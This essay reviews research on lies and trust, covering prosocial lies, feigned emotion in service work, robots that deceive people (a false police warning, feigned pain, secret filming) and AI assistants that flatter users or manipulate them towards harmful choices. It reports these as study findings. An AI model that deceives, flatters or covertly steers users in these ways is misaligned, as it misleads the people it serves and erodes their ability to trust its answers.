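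Le and Chopik accept that prosocial lies can help to preserve a relationship when the truth would cause unnecessary harm, for example when it means telling someone that you dislike a gift or that their cooking is bad. A lie about a gift may never matter again, but a husband who praises his wife's bad cooking will probably have to keep lying about it, which gives her more chances to find out and more past compliments to doubt when she does.

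Carers of people with dementia sometimes go along with a mistaken belief or tell a white lie. There is some evidence that this can reduce symptoms and the use of restraints, though Le and Chopik say more research is needed to establish whether it does more good than harm. Unlike a wife choosing a dress, a person with dementia may be unable to understand the truth or act on it.

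## Feigned emotion and customer trust in service work

A wife expects her husband to mean what he says about her dress. A hotel guest expects much less sincerity from a clerk who says he is delighted to see her, because she knows the hotel pays him to be pleasant. If she overhears him complaining about guests, she may be a little hurt, but she probably half suspected he didn't mean it.

Service work is a useful test of the view that listeners discount what a speaker would say whether or not they meant it, because employees are paid to be friendly. If customers completely discounted an employee's friendliness, they wouldn't care whether it was sincere. Experiments suggest that they do care, though most of this research measured satisfaction rather than trust.

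### Two ways to produce a smile

The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983) for managing one's feelings to produce the display an employer pays for. She studied flight attendants, among others, and distinguished two ways of doing this work. In surface acting, an employee shows an emotion she does not feel, for example by smiling at a passenger who annoys her. In deep acting, she makes herself feel it. Airline trainers encouraged attendants to imagine that a rude passenger had recently been through something terrible, so they would feel sympathy for him.

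An attendant who has talked herself into sympathy feels it when she smiles, so her smile is not false in the way a false compliment is. The passenger may still be wrong about why she is smiling if he thinks she likes him. Surface acting is closer to lying, because the employee's face doesn't match her feelings.

Rafaeli and Sutton (1987) also distinguished employees who fake emotions "in good faith", because they accept that it is part of the job, from those who fake "in bad faith", because they don't. An attendant who fakes in good faith may think that a tired traveller deserves a warm welcome whatever her own mood, so her smile resembles a prosocial lie. One who fakes in bad faith may smile only because her supervisor is watching, and passengers can't easily tell the difference.

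Such faking is common. Mann (1999) put the share of customer interactions that involve inauthentic displays at up to two-thirds.

### What customers can learn from a smile they expect

If every clerk has to smile, a guest learns nothing about a clerk's feelings from whether he smiles, but she may learn something from how he smiles. Suppose half the clerks are pleased to see her, the other half are surface acting, and a felt smile looks real to her 90% of the time. How much she learns then depends on how often a feigned smile also looks real.

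| Feigned smiles that look real to her | Chance he is pleased if his smile looks real | Chance he is pleased if it looks forced |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 67% | 15% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

The guest in the top row can't tell real smiles from forced ones, so she ignores them. The guest in the middle row can tell them apart fairly well, so a real-looking smile raises her confidence by 17 percentage points and a forced-looking one lowers it by 35. The figures are invented, but they show why an unconvincing smile could hurt a clerk more than a convincing one helps him.

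Many firms have responded by requiring employees to show authentic positive emotions, and some train them to do so, with mixed results. This resembles the exaggeration in Crawford and Sobel's model. Once customers discount ordinary smiles, firms want more convincing ones, but if enough employees learned to produce those, customers would have reason to discount them too.

Standard wording can also hide real goodwill. In *A dyadic model of customer orientation*, Brach and colleagues (2015) examined whether customers recognize how much an employee cares about serving them, and whether authentic displays of emotion help them do so. They found that service scripts and customers' accuracy in detecting acting both affected these relationships. An employee who has to recite the same greeting as everyone else has few ways to show that she means it, much like an honest colleague whose praise sounds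 like flattery.

### Varying the smile and its sincerity separately

In *Are All Smiles Created Equal?* (2006), Hennig-Thurau, Groth and colleagues had 223 consumers take part in a simulated service encounter with actors playing the employees. The actors smiled either more or less, using either surface acting or deep acting, for four combinations in all. According to the theory of emotional contagion, people unconsciously catch the moods they see in others, so more smiling should have made customers happier whatever the actor felt.

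The authenticity of an employee's display affected customers' emotions, but the amount of smiling had no detectable effect. Customers responded better to deep acting. This is roughly what the discounting view predicts, since any employee can smile more on instruction but looking sincere is harder.

However, actors who had worked themselves into a warm mood may also have listened more closely or spoken more kindly, so customers may have been responding to better service. The experiment also shows that people respond well to warmth an employee has produced for the job through deep acting, but not that they can tell it from spontaneous warmth.

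Evidence from real encounters also casts doubt on contagion. In *Service with a smile and encounter satisfaction*, Barger and Grandey (2006) had independent coders record how strongly employees and customers smiled at three points in an encounter, and 173 of the customers then completed a survey. Customers tended to mirror the employee's smile, but their opinion of the service quality, not their mood, explained why smiling was related to satisfaction. They may have regarded a smile as part of good service, in which case it could please them without persuading them that the employee liked them.

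A sincere smile may do little to satisfy a customer who is getting bad service. In *Is "service with a smile" enough?*, Grandey, Fisk and colleagues (2005) showed people videos of a hotel check-in, varying how authentic the clerk's friendliness looked and how well the clerk did the job. Authenticity made the clerk seem friendlier, but it increased satisfaction only when the clerk did the job well.

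### How well customers detect the acting

Groth, Hennig-Thurau and Walsh (2009) surveyed the employee and the customer in 285 service interactions. Employees reported how much surface and deep acting they had done, and customers reported how much they thought the employee had done. The researchers compared the two reports to measure how accurately each customer had detected the acting.

Deep acting was associated with better evaluations of the service. Surface acting was associated with worse evaluations mainly when customers recognized it, and the effects of both kinds of acting were generally stronger among customers who detected them more accurately. This fits the table above, where a guest who can't spot a feigned smile has no reason to blame the clerk for it. But accuracy was not randomly assigned, and regular customers may both know an employee well enough to recognize her acting and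 have firmer opinions of the service. Employees may also misreport their own acting.

In a meta-analysis of 95 independent samples, Hülsheger and Schewe (2011) found a correlation of 0.37 between deep acting and customer satisfaction. Surface acting and the strain of having to show feelings one lacks had weak negative correlations with performance (−0.05 to −0.20) and stronger correlations with employees' poor wellbeing (0.39 to 0.48). Surface acting may therefore harm employees more than it harms their performance, but the correlations can't establish this, since unhappy employees also have more feelings to hide.

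### Satisfied customers and trusting customers

These studies asked customers about topics such as satisfaction, friendliness, service quality and whether they would come back. The measure closest to benevolence-based trust is whether customers think an employee cares about their needs. None of the measures shows whether customers would believe what an employee tells them. A guest can be satisfied with a hotel clerk and still not believe him when he says only the most expensive rooms are left, and she may come back because the hotel is near the station.

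In some experiments on exaggerated emotion, customers tended to trust service staff less when the staff showed intense emotion than when they showed mild emotion, partly because the intense displays seemed less authentic. For example, a customer might be wary of a bookseller who looked very upset that a novel was out of stock.

Research on negotiation suggests that which emotion a person feigns also matters. People who know that an opponent has exaggerated his anger trust him less. In one laboratory negotiation, fake anger reduced trust compared with real anger or no emotion, but only among people who scored low on dialectical thinking, the tendency to accept apparent contradictions. By contrast, negotiators who learned that someone had expressed happiness while feeling angry often saw this as a sacrifice and responded more favourably.

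The difference between faking anger and hiding it resembles the one between selfish and prosocial lies. A negotiator fakes anger to get a larger share, whereas someone who hides his anger behind a smile seems to be giving something up. Patients could also see a nurse's smile as a sacrifice if they knew she was exhausted. Customers are less likely to see a car salesman's smile that way, since he is hoping for a commission.

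### Colleagues who hide their hardship

Levine and Wald (2020), in *Fibbing about your feelings*, studied trust among colleagues rather than customers. In six experiments using face-to-face conversations, videos and written scenarios, they compared people who feigned happiness during a personal hardship with people who showed their distress. Participants trusted the feigners more and were more likely to hire them, even though they thought them more dishonest.

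This partly supports Levine's claim that every lie does some damage to the liar's credibility. But participants seem to have trusted the feigners more because they thought them resilient, whereas in Levine's experiments with Schweitzer the liar gained trust by seeming kinder. Of the three grounds of trust that Mayer and colleagues describe, resilience is closest to ability. A manager who learns that an applicant stayed cheerful through a divorce may conclude that the applicant can cope with a difficult client, without thinking him especially kind or truthful.

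The result therefore doesn't show that feigned happiness increases benevolence-based trust, and gives no reason to think it increases integrity-based trust. The applicant might get the job and still not be trusted to tell the truth about how he feels.

Levine and Wald found the benefit only in professional settings. A friend who pretends to be happy after a death in the family may seem to be keeping people at a distance, and friends usually have less need than employers to know that someone can keep working. The benefit also didn't come from following workplace rules about which emotions to show. This makes it doubtful that the findings extend to the hotel clerk, whose smile mostly shows that he follows such rules. The guest doesn't know whether he is having a hard week, so she has no reason to admire his resilience.

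### Whether a required smile deceives anyone

If a clerk smiles at a guest because his employer requires it, and the guest knows this, he may not expect to mislead her, so his smile is not obviously a lie. It resembles the perfunctory "fine" that DePaulo and colleagues did not count as a lie. The guest can reasonably take the smile to mean that the clerk intends to treat her politely, which may well be true however he feels.

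Customers respond to authenticity, which is hard to explain if no one ever takes a smile as a sign of feeling. They seem to give little weight to a smile itself but to treat a convincing one as evidence that the employee is glad to see them. A surface actor who smiles convincingly can therefore mislead them, and some employers train their staff to do this. Customers could instead be enjoying a good performance, as theatre audiences do without believing that the actors are in love. If so, telling customers that an employee was acting shouldn't change how they feel about her. Surface acting is associated with worse evaluations among customers who detect it. This counts against the second explanation, though those customers may simply be reacting to a bad performance.

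How feigned emotion affects customer trust probably depends on what the customer is led to believe. A cashier's routine smile deceives few people. But a waiter who uses the same smile to convince a lonely regular that they are friends, in order to get better tips, is deceiving him about something he cares about. The regular may not find out until the waiter changes jobs and never calls.

### When the smile comes with a false claim

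A friendly mechanic might tell a customer that she needs new brake pads when she doesn't. She knew that he might be friendly for business reasons, but she hadn't agreed to be misled about her brakes. The lie isn't prosocial either, since he profits at her expense. A shop assistant who says that an unflattering jacket looks wonderful may have a better excuse if he thinks the customer will enjoy wearing it. But he is guessing at what she wants, as paternalistic liars do, and he may earn a commission.

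A mechanic's smile may make his claims more persuasive. According to Groth, Hennig-Thurau and Wang, when customers can't easily judge parts of a service, such as legal services or car repair, they use friendly displays as a substitute. Customers also have trouble checking what they are told in these services, so friendliness may influence them most when they are least protected against a false claim.

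A small increase in a customer's confidence in a mechanic can cost her money. Suppose he recommends new brake pads for $200, and a second opinion costs $40. If a quarter of such recommendations are false, accepting them unchecked wastes $50 on average, so she does better to pay for the second opinion. But if his manner raises her confidence in him from 75% to 85%, she will expect to waste only $30 and won't check, which costs her an extra $10 on average.

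The mechanic might also influence her through her mood. In five experiments, Dunn and Schweitzer (2005), in *Feeling and believing*, found that happiness and gratitude made people more trusting even when the cause of the emotion had nothing to do with the person they were judging. A warm welcome could therefore make a customer readier to believe a claim about her brakes. But emotions had no such effect when people knew what had caused the emotion or already knew the person. So a customer who reminds herself that the garage wants her in a good mood may be harder to influence, as may one who has used the same mechanic for years. Hennig-Thurau and colleagues' results also suggest that the mechanic would need to seem sincere, since smiling more did not improve customers' moods.

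Customers are likely to react differently to discovering a feigned smile than to discovering a false claim. If a customer learns only that her cheerful mechanic was in a bad mood that day, she has no reason to doubt what he said about her brakes. If she learns that the brakes he said needed replacing were fine, she has reason to doubt his earlier recommendations, and his friendliness may look like a sales tactic. She will probably also be angry, and Dunn and Schweitzer found that anger reduces trust in unrelated settings, so the next mechanic may have trouble persuading her even if he is honest. He could show her the worn pads so that she doesn't have to rely on his word or manner.

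## Trust in robots after they are revealed to have deceived people

A customer who learns that her mechanic invented a fault in her brakes can be fairly sure why he did it. If her dashboard showed a false warning, she would probably blame a sensor. She might not suspect that the manufacturer had designed the car to give false warnings, even if it had done so to make her drive more carefully.

In Levine and Schweitzer's experiments, people trusted a kind liar because his lie showed that he meant well. But people may doubt that a robot means anything by the same lie, so it could lose credibility without gaining goodwill. They may also mistake the lie for a malfunction and think the robot less competent but no less honest.

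### Whether people credit machines with good intentions

People seem willing to judge a robot's intentions. *Too good to be true* (2024) compares reactions to a person and a robot offering a free cookie, sometimes with $2. When the offer was only a cookie, participants thought the robot's intentions were as good as the person's. Adding money made the offer look suspicious, especially when it came from the person. Participants then rated the robot's intentions 0.78 standard deviations better than the person's and thought the robot had fewer hidden reasons for making the offer.

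This is encouraging for trust in a robot whose motives are unclear, but it doesn't show that people think robots care about them. Participants may have suspected the robot less because they thought it was incapable of scheming, and a machine with that limitation may also be incapable of good intentions.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, found more resistance. Participants advised by a robot often would not accept that it had moral understanding, even when they agreed with its advice. One wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness". Participants with a human adviser struggled with the same moral conflicts but differed in how far they trusted the source.

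According to *Responsible (use of) AI*, it is still unclear whether people will attribute an AI system's helpful behaviour to benevolence or to programming. The paper cites research by Lyons and colleagues in which a robot benefited most from stating a benevolent intention when it also had the most freedom to act on it. A rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help, then drives past because it has to follow a fixed route, would probably make a worse impression than one that said nothing. By the same reasoning, people might give a robot more credit for a kind lie if it seemed to have chosen the lie itself, but they might also blame it more.

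Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, asked people in the United States about AI systems that deceive as part of a job and about humans who deceive in the same jobs. Attitudes towards the two were similar in some ways and different in others, which suggests that people don't always judge deceptive machines more harshly than deceptive humans.

### A false warning on the way to hospital

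Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023), in *Lying About Lying*, tested what a robot can say after someone discovers that it gave false information. In their driving simulation, 341 people online and another 20 in person had to rush a friend to hospital, knowing that the friend would die if they took too long. As they set off, a robotic assistant warned them that its sensors had detected police ahead and advised them to stay under the speed limit. There were no police. When participants arrived, they learned this and asked the robot why it had given them false information. It gave one of five responses, assigned at random:

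- It said it was sorry for deceiving them.
- It apologized for the deception in emotional terms, from the bottom of its heart, and asked for forgiveness.
- It apologized and explained that it had expected them to drive recklessly because they were upset, and had thought that deceiving them was the best way to slow them down.
- It said only that it was sorry, without admitting that it had lied.
- It neither apologized nor admitted anything, and simply announced that they had arrived.

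None of these responses fully restored trust, though the bare "I'm sorry" came closest. But when the robot told participants outright that it had deceived them, the explanation repaired trust better than the other two apologies.

The bare apology did better than the announcement, and both left participants free to think that a sensor had failed, so apologizing seems to have helped. The bare apology also did better than the apology for deceiving participants. Those two differed only in whether the robot admitted the lie, so the admission seems to have done harm.

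Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver would rate her trust in the robot at 6 out of 10 after a sensor fault and at 3 after a lie. If she thinks a fault is 90% likely and a lie 10% likely, her trust should be about 5.7. If the robot then admitted that it lied, her trust would fall to 3 unless its explanation made up the difference. A robot could therefore lose more trust by admitting a lie than it regains by apologizing.

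The researchers found this worrying because the bare apology exploits people's assumption that false information from a robot is a system error. Webber concluded that people won't realize a robot has deceived them unless they are told explicitly. A company that tested these five responses on its customers and adopted the most effective one would therefore be adopting a response that helps conceal the lie.

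The explanation was the only response that gave participants a reason to think the robot had meant well. Its advantage over the other admissions suggests that people may give a machine some credit for good intentions. However, participants also learned from it that the robot was likely to lie when it judged that they were upset. They could have found that useful without believing the robot cared about them.

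The lie was also paternalistic in Lupoli and colleagues' sense, because a driver with a dying friend in the car might reasonably prefer to risk speeding. People might be more forgiving of a lie whose benefit they could not dispute. But Rogers has said that in all of the group's earlier work, people lost trust in a robot when they found out it had lied to them, even when the lie was meant to benefit them.

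On that evidence, a robot does lose trust when it tells a kind lie, and any credit it gets for its intentions is too small to make up for the loss. But this doesn't show that people would have trusted the robot more if it had told the truth. Levine and Schweitzer's kind liars looked good compared with people who had told a hurtful truth, and a robot that told a hurtful truth might lose trust too.

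The question may become more pressing as robots take on social roles. Rogers (2024), in *What Happens When a Robot Lies to You?*, argues that a robot designed to learn from humans and show social competence may also reproduce their lies.

### Lies about the world, hidden abilities and feigned pain

The philosopher John Danaher distinguished three ways in which a robot can deceive people. It can misrepresent the outside world, conceal an ability that it has, or seem to have an ability or feeling that it lacks. Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, analysed the answers of 498 people, each of whom had read one of three stories online:

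- In the first story, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her robot carer when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago. The robot tells her that he will be home soon.
- In the second, a robot housekeeper in a holiday rental secretly films a guest while it cleans.
- In the third, a robot working in a shop helps a colleague called Anita to carry a couch. It complains that it will be sore the next day, although it can't feel anything. Anita is concerned, tells it to stop, and asks another worker to help instead.

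Participants rated their approval from −100 to 100 and the robot's deceptiveness from 0 to 100.

| What the robot did | Approval | Deceptiveness | Called it deceptive | Said nothing could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lied about the dead husband | 22.7 | 62.4 | 93 of 169 | 10 |
| Filmed the guest | −74.6 | 78.3 | 117 of 161 | 58 |
| Feigned pain | −39.3 | 60.4 | 92 of 166 | 38 |

People thought the lie to Maria and the feigned pain were about equally deceptive, but they tended to approve of the lie and disapprove of the feigned pain, so they didn't judge the robots only by how deceptive they were. Opinions about the lie varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many people must have disapproved of it.

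The researchers asked participants how they would justify what the robot did. Of those who read about Maria, 64 mentioned preventing harm and 34 mentioned sparing her feelings. Of those who read about the filming, 23 suggested it was for security, since the story included recent robberies nearby, and 15 suggested it was to check the quality of the cleaning. Of those who read about the feigned pain, 44 said the robot was trying to bond with its colleagues.

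These reasons show that people can see a kind purpose in a robot's lie, but the researchers had asked participants to justify the lie. The same reasons might be less persuasive if a robot gave them in its own defence.

The three stories also differ in who benefits, which makes it hard to tell whether people objected to the type of deception or to its purpose. Only the lie to Maria is clearly prosocial. The filming serves the owner of the house at the guest's expense, and the robot that feigns pain leaves another worker to carry the couch. People might accept a robot that hid a camera to check whether a frail owner had fallen, or condemn one that lied about the weather to keep her indoors. Rosero and colleagues recommend that future research use several stories for each type of deception.

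They also measured approval, not trust, and their participants were onlookers to a lie that Maria never discovers. Someone who approves of the robot lying to comfort Maria might still prefer that a different robot tell him whether his own test results had arrived.

*It Is the Way You Lie* (Rossi, Falcone and Rossi, 2024) reported a different ranking among people who dealt with a robot themselves. Its 63 participants played a game with an assistive robot that deceived them in one of Danaher's three ways. Feigning an inner state damaged their trust in the robot, and their general opinion of it, more than either of the other types did. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a hidden camera in someone's holiday home is much more serious than anything likely to happen in a game.

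If people do resent feigned feelings, apologizing is a problem for robots. A robot that says it is sorry from the bottom of its heart claims a feeling it presumably lacks, so its apology for one deception is close to being another. The same is true of a robot that tries to earn trust by saying it lied because it cares.

### Who gets the blame, and who might get the credit

Unlike most human lies, a robot's deception can also implicate the people who built or programmed it. Of the 161 people who read about the filming, 111 said that the owner or manager of the house had also deceived someone, and 16 mentioned the robot's programmer or creator. Only 32 thought the robot alone was deceptive. In the other two stories, most people blamed only the robot. Just 36 mentioned a programmer or developer in Maria's case, and 21 in Anita's.

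Some participants were less consistent than one would expect from these figures. In Anita's case, when asked about justification, 46 people said that the robot was only following its programming or couldn't deceive anyone. Many of them still didn't accuse its programmers of deception. Rosero and colleagues worry that companies could exploit this by using robots for deception that the companies would otherwise be blamed for.

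The researchers didn't ask who deserved credit for the lie to Maria. A relative who thinks the robot merely follows its programming might see the lie as a sign that its designers care about patients, and trust the company more. Or she could conclude that the company is willing to program its products to lie, which would give her reason to doubt every robot it sells, whereas a lie by a human carer would mostly damage trust in that carer.

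### A robot that teases people with an ice cream

Turkish ice cream sellers often tease customers by holding out a cone and pulling it away several times before letting them take it. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does this with an imitation cone on the end of a 55-centimetre rod. They recruited 91 people and analysed data from 90. Each participant received the cone once directly and once after five tricks, in random order and with no warning about the tricks.

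Participants enjoyed the tricks and found them engaging, and they thought the robot was slightly more competent when it performed them. But they also rated it as less reliable, transparent, ethical and benevolent, and felt less safe. After setting aside variation due to other causes, the tricks accounted for 50% of the remaining variation in ratings of reliability, 36% for transparency, 27% for benevolence and 15% for ethics. By convention, 14% counts as a large effect.

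The fall in perceived benevolence is the most relevant result here, because the researchers meant the deception to be fun and participants did enjoy it. Apparently people can enjoy a deceptive robot without thinking that it is being good to them. The groups that received the shortest and longest versions of the teasing gave similar ratings on every measure, although the longest had four times as many repetitions.

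Deception may not have caused all of these effects. A rod swinging quickly near someone's hand may feel unsafe even if it isn't misleading anyone, and a robot that keeps failing to hand over a cone is plainly unreliable. A third condition, with equally fast and showy movements but no feints, would have helped isolate the effect of deception. The robot also made no false claims, and participants could see the trick as it happened, so there was no lie for them to discover later.

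Although people trusted the robot less when it played tricks, overall they said they would pay about the same for its ice cream with or without them. Those who had the longest version said they would pay $9.87 with the tricks and $4.59 without, but answers varied so much that the difference may not mean much. Being entertaining may matter more to an ice cream seller than seeming trustworthy, but a hospital could hardly accept that trade-off in a robot that hands out medicine.

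### Repair after an error and repair after a lie

Most research on how robots can regain trust is about trust lost through mistakes. Esterwood and Robert frame the problem this way in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction), and describe the research as too fragmented to show whether strategies that work between people also work for robots.

Esterwood and Robert had 164 people work with a robot that loaded boxes in a virtual warehouse and sometimes picked the wrong one. It then apologized, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. Thomas reports in *Robots who goof* that explanations did most to restore the robot's perceived integrity, whether it looked like a person or a mechanical arm. Promises restored both perceived integrity and perceived benevolence better than apologies did, and apologies did better than denials. These results were preliminary,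 with only 19 to 24 people in each group.

In that experiment, the robot falsely claimed to have picked the correct box. Its denial is therefore the closest of the four to a lie, though participants may have thought that the robot had misread the serial number both times.

Displays of regret can also help restore trust after a mistake. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks like those on a building site. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust when the task was to deliver materials and 38% when it was to gather information. The recovery came mostly from higher ratings of the robot's interaction and communication, and less from ratings of its competence.

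*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied something between an error and a lie. In a firefighting game, 38 people worked with a robot that refused to help them at a critical moment. It told half of them "I'm busy" and the other half that it first had to help someone leave the building. The robot was helping someone leave in both versions, but players couldn't see this. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

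| What the robot said | Before the refusal | Just after it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| It had to help someone else first | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial loss of trust, but players who heard it regained about 98% of the trust they had lost, while players who didn't regained about 51%. Those who heard the explanation also rated the robot's integrity higher after the game than before it, while the others rated it lower. The two robots differed only in what they said, so this is some of the best evidence that people respond to a machine's good reasons.

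Webb and colleagues' finding about explanations may not carry over to lies. Their robot had told players nothing false, so they had no reason to doubt its explanation. A driver who has just learned that her robot invented a police patrol has to decide whether its explanation is also false. In *Lying About Lying*, the explanation still worked better than the other admissions, so some drivers presumably believed it.

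How well a robot repairs trust also depends on the kind of explanation it gives. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot disobeyed a person's directions in a navigation task. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it blamed a failure of integrity. A robot that admits to lying can't blame a faulty sensor, so it loses the most effective kind of explanation and has to convince people that it had a good reason to lie.

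Researchers still focus on robots' errors rather than their lies. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) describes a planned online experiment on whether jokes help a warehouse robot regain trust after minor and serious mistakes. To separate the effect of a lie from that of an error, researchers could keep the robot's conduct and apology the same, but tell half the participants that it had misread its sensors and the other half that it had read them correctly and lied. The 2006 experiment on repair between people similarly kept the partner's conduct the same. If researchers also varied whether the lie had helped the participant, they could test whether good intentions earn a robot any trust that an honest mistake would not.

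## What the findings imply for AI assistants that comfort users with falsehoods

An AI assistant can start telling people comforting falsehoods without anyone deciding that it should, whereas someone had to write the robot's false warning about the police. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. Developers then train the models further to give them a particular manner.

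### How a warm manner can make a model less accurate

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how a friendlier manner affects a model's accuracy. They took 3,667 answers that ChatGPT had given to real users and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten answers.

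The researchers asked the original and warm versions of each model about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions made more mistakes, especially when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
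|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

(The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for the question alone was 6.8 points.) In the article's illustration, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model politely corrects him, while the warm one says it is sorry and agrees with him.

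To test whether further training alone made the models worse, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of them on answers rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept most of their ability in mathematics and general knowledge, which suggests that warmth itself caused the decline. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a weaker and less consistent effect. All five models date from 2024, and large developers use more elaborate training, so current assistants may behave differently.

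It is doubtful whether these falsehoods are lies, since a lie requires an intention to mislead. One explanation the researchers suggest is that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns from human writing to sound warm may also learn to distort the truth.

As the first row of the table shows, the warm models made more mistakes even on questions where nobody's feelings were at stake. Someone who catches a warm assistant flattering her may therefore have good reason to doubt its medical facts too, whereas the discounting view holds that a listener can still believe a known flatterer about plain facts.

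### What users think before they find out

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where members of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

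The researchers then ran three experiments on how this affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a response that either endorsed or criticized their actions. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant set up to do one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after the flattering response, on seven-point scales.

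| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| I would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

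Performance trust is belief in the adviser's capability, which corresponds to ability in Mayer and colleagues' scheme. Moral trust is belief in the adviser's integrity, and is closest to integrity-based trust. None of the ratings directly measures whether people thought the assistant meant well. The first row is perhaps the best evidence that people believed the assistant, because their view of their own conduct moved towards what it had told them.

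Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people think better of the assistant's integrity, whereas Levine and Schweitzer found in their Study 4 that kind lies made people less willing to rely on the liar's word. The difference is that Levine and Schweitzer's participants knew about the lies. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the flattering assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

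The comparison has the same weakness as the first trust-game experiments, because the only alternative to flattery was disapproval. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral responses as agreement.

The flattery may also not have been kind. Someone who wrongly believes she was in the right may lose a friend over it, and the friend doesn't get an apology. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

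People seem to penalize a more honest assistant in everyday tasks too. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated their trust in an assistant designed to be objective at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for an ordinary one. They also rated the objective assistant lower on satisfaction and respect. Its tone, as well as its honesty, may have reduced their trust. The ordinary assistant was quite sycophantic, so a developer that made its product more honest might see its ratings fall at first.

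### What happens when they find out

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic. Users learned from the withdrawal that ChatGPT had been flattering people, but not which of the compliments they had received were false. Someone who had shown it a business plan that month had reason to question everything it had said. Nobody seems to have measured the same users' trust before and after, so we can't tell from this episode how much trust they lost, or which kind.

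Some evidence of how users react comes from Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on the discussion site Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. The users they describe reacted in ways that resemble all three views:

- Some still valued the assistant's support, particularly if they were isolated or dealing with trauma. One, who worked in mental health, thought its validation could help people heal.
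- Others stopped believing it more generally. One had noticed it reversing its answers about medicine, cars and current events, and concluded that it was trying to agree with the user instead of being accurate.
- Another had learned to skip the compliments and read only what followed them.

ChatGPT's praise convinced one user that a project would succeed. After learning that the praise was flattery, the user abandoned the project and no longer knew what to believe. The user had made plans based on the praise, whereas a false compliment about a dress is soon forgotten.

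Noshin and colleagues used word lists to estimate how common each theme was. They found positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour in about 10% of the discussions, negative feelings in about 9%, and a loss of trust in only about 1.3%. These figures are rough, and we can't infer from them how a typical user would react, because people who post about flattery have already noticed it.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, came closer to an experiment on discovery. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with an assistant that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the assistant might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. Others saw no banner, or one saying only that the chatbot was AI.

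The warning about flattery lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11, both small effects. It had no detectable effect on how far people felt that the assistant understood, accepted and cared for them. This partly resembles Levine and Schweitzer's Study 4, in which prosocial lies lowered integrity-based trust but raised benevolence-based trust, though here people did not feel more cared for.

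The warning banner also didn't clearly change what people thought about their conflict. People who saw it were about as sure that they were in the right, and about as willing to make amends, as people who didn't. It may have helped a little, since it could have reduced this confidence by up to about 0.19 standard deviations, and the researchers had decided in advance that only effects below 0.15 were too small to matter. Still, people can apparently lower their opinion of an assistant's honesty and go on being influenced by it, so a fall in reported trust doesn't protect them much.

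Warning people that an assistant may flatter them has a weaker effect than their learning that it just did. At the end of the study, the researchers told all participants that the assistant had been instructed to take the participants' side. They did not ask about trust again afterward, which would have measured the effect of this discovery.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) used more specific warnings. Their 488 participants asked for advice from an assistant that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. For about half of them, the chat window marked each manipulative phrase after the first few replies and showed an explanation of what the assistant might be trying to achieve. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the assistant's goal than the other participants' beliefs did. They also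 thought the assistant less ethical, reliable and well-intentioned.

These warnings may have worked better because they pointed to particular phrases, or because they revealed a harmful motive. The second explanation would fit Levine and Schweitzer's claim that selfishness does more damage than deception. The two studies of warnings differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

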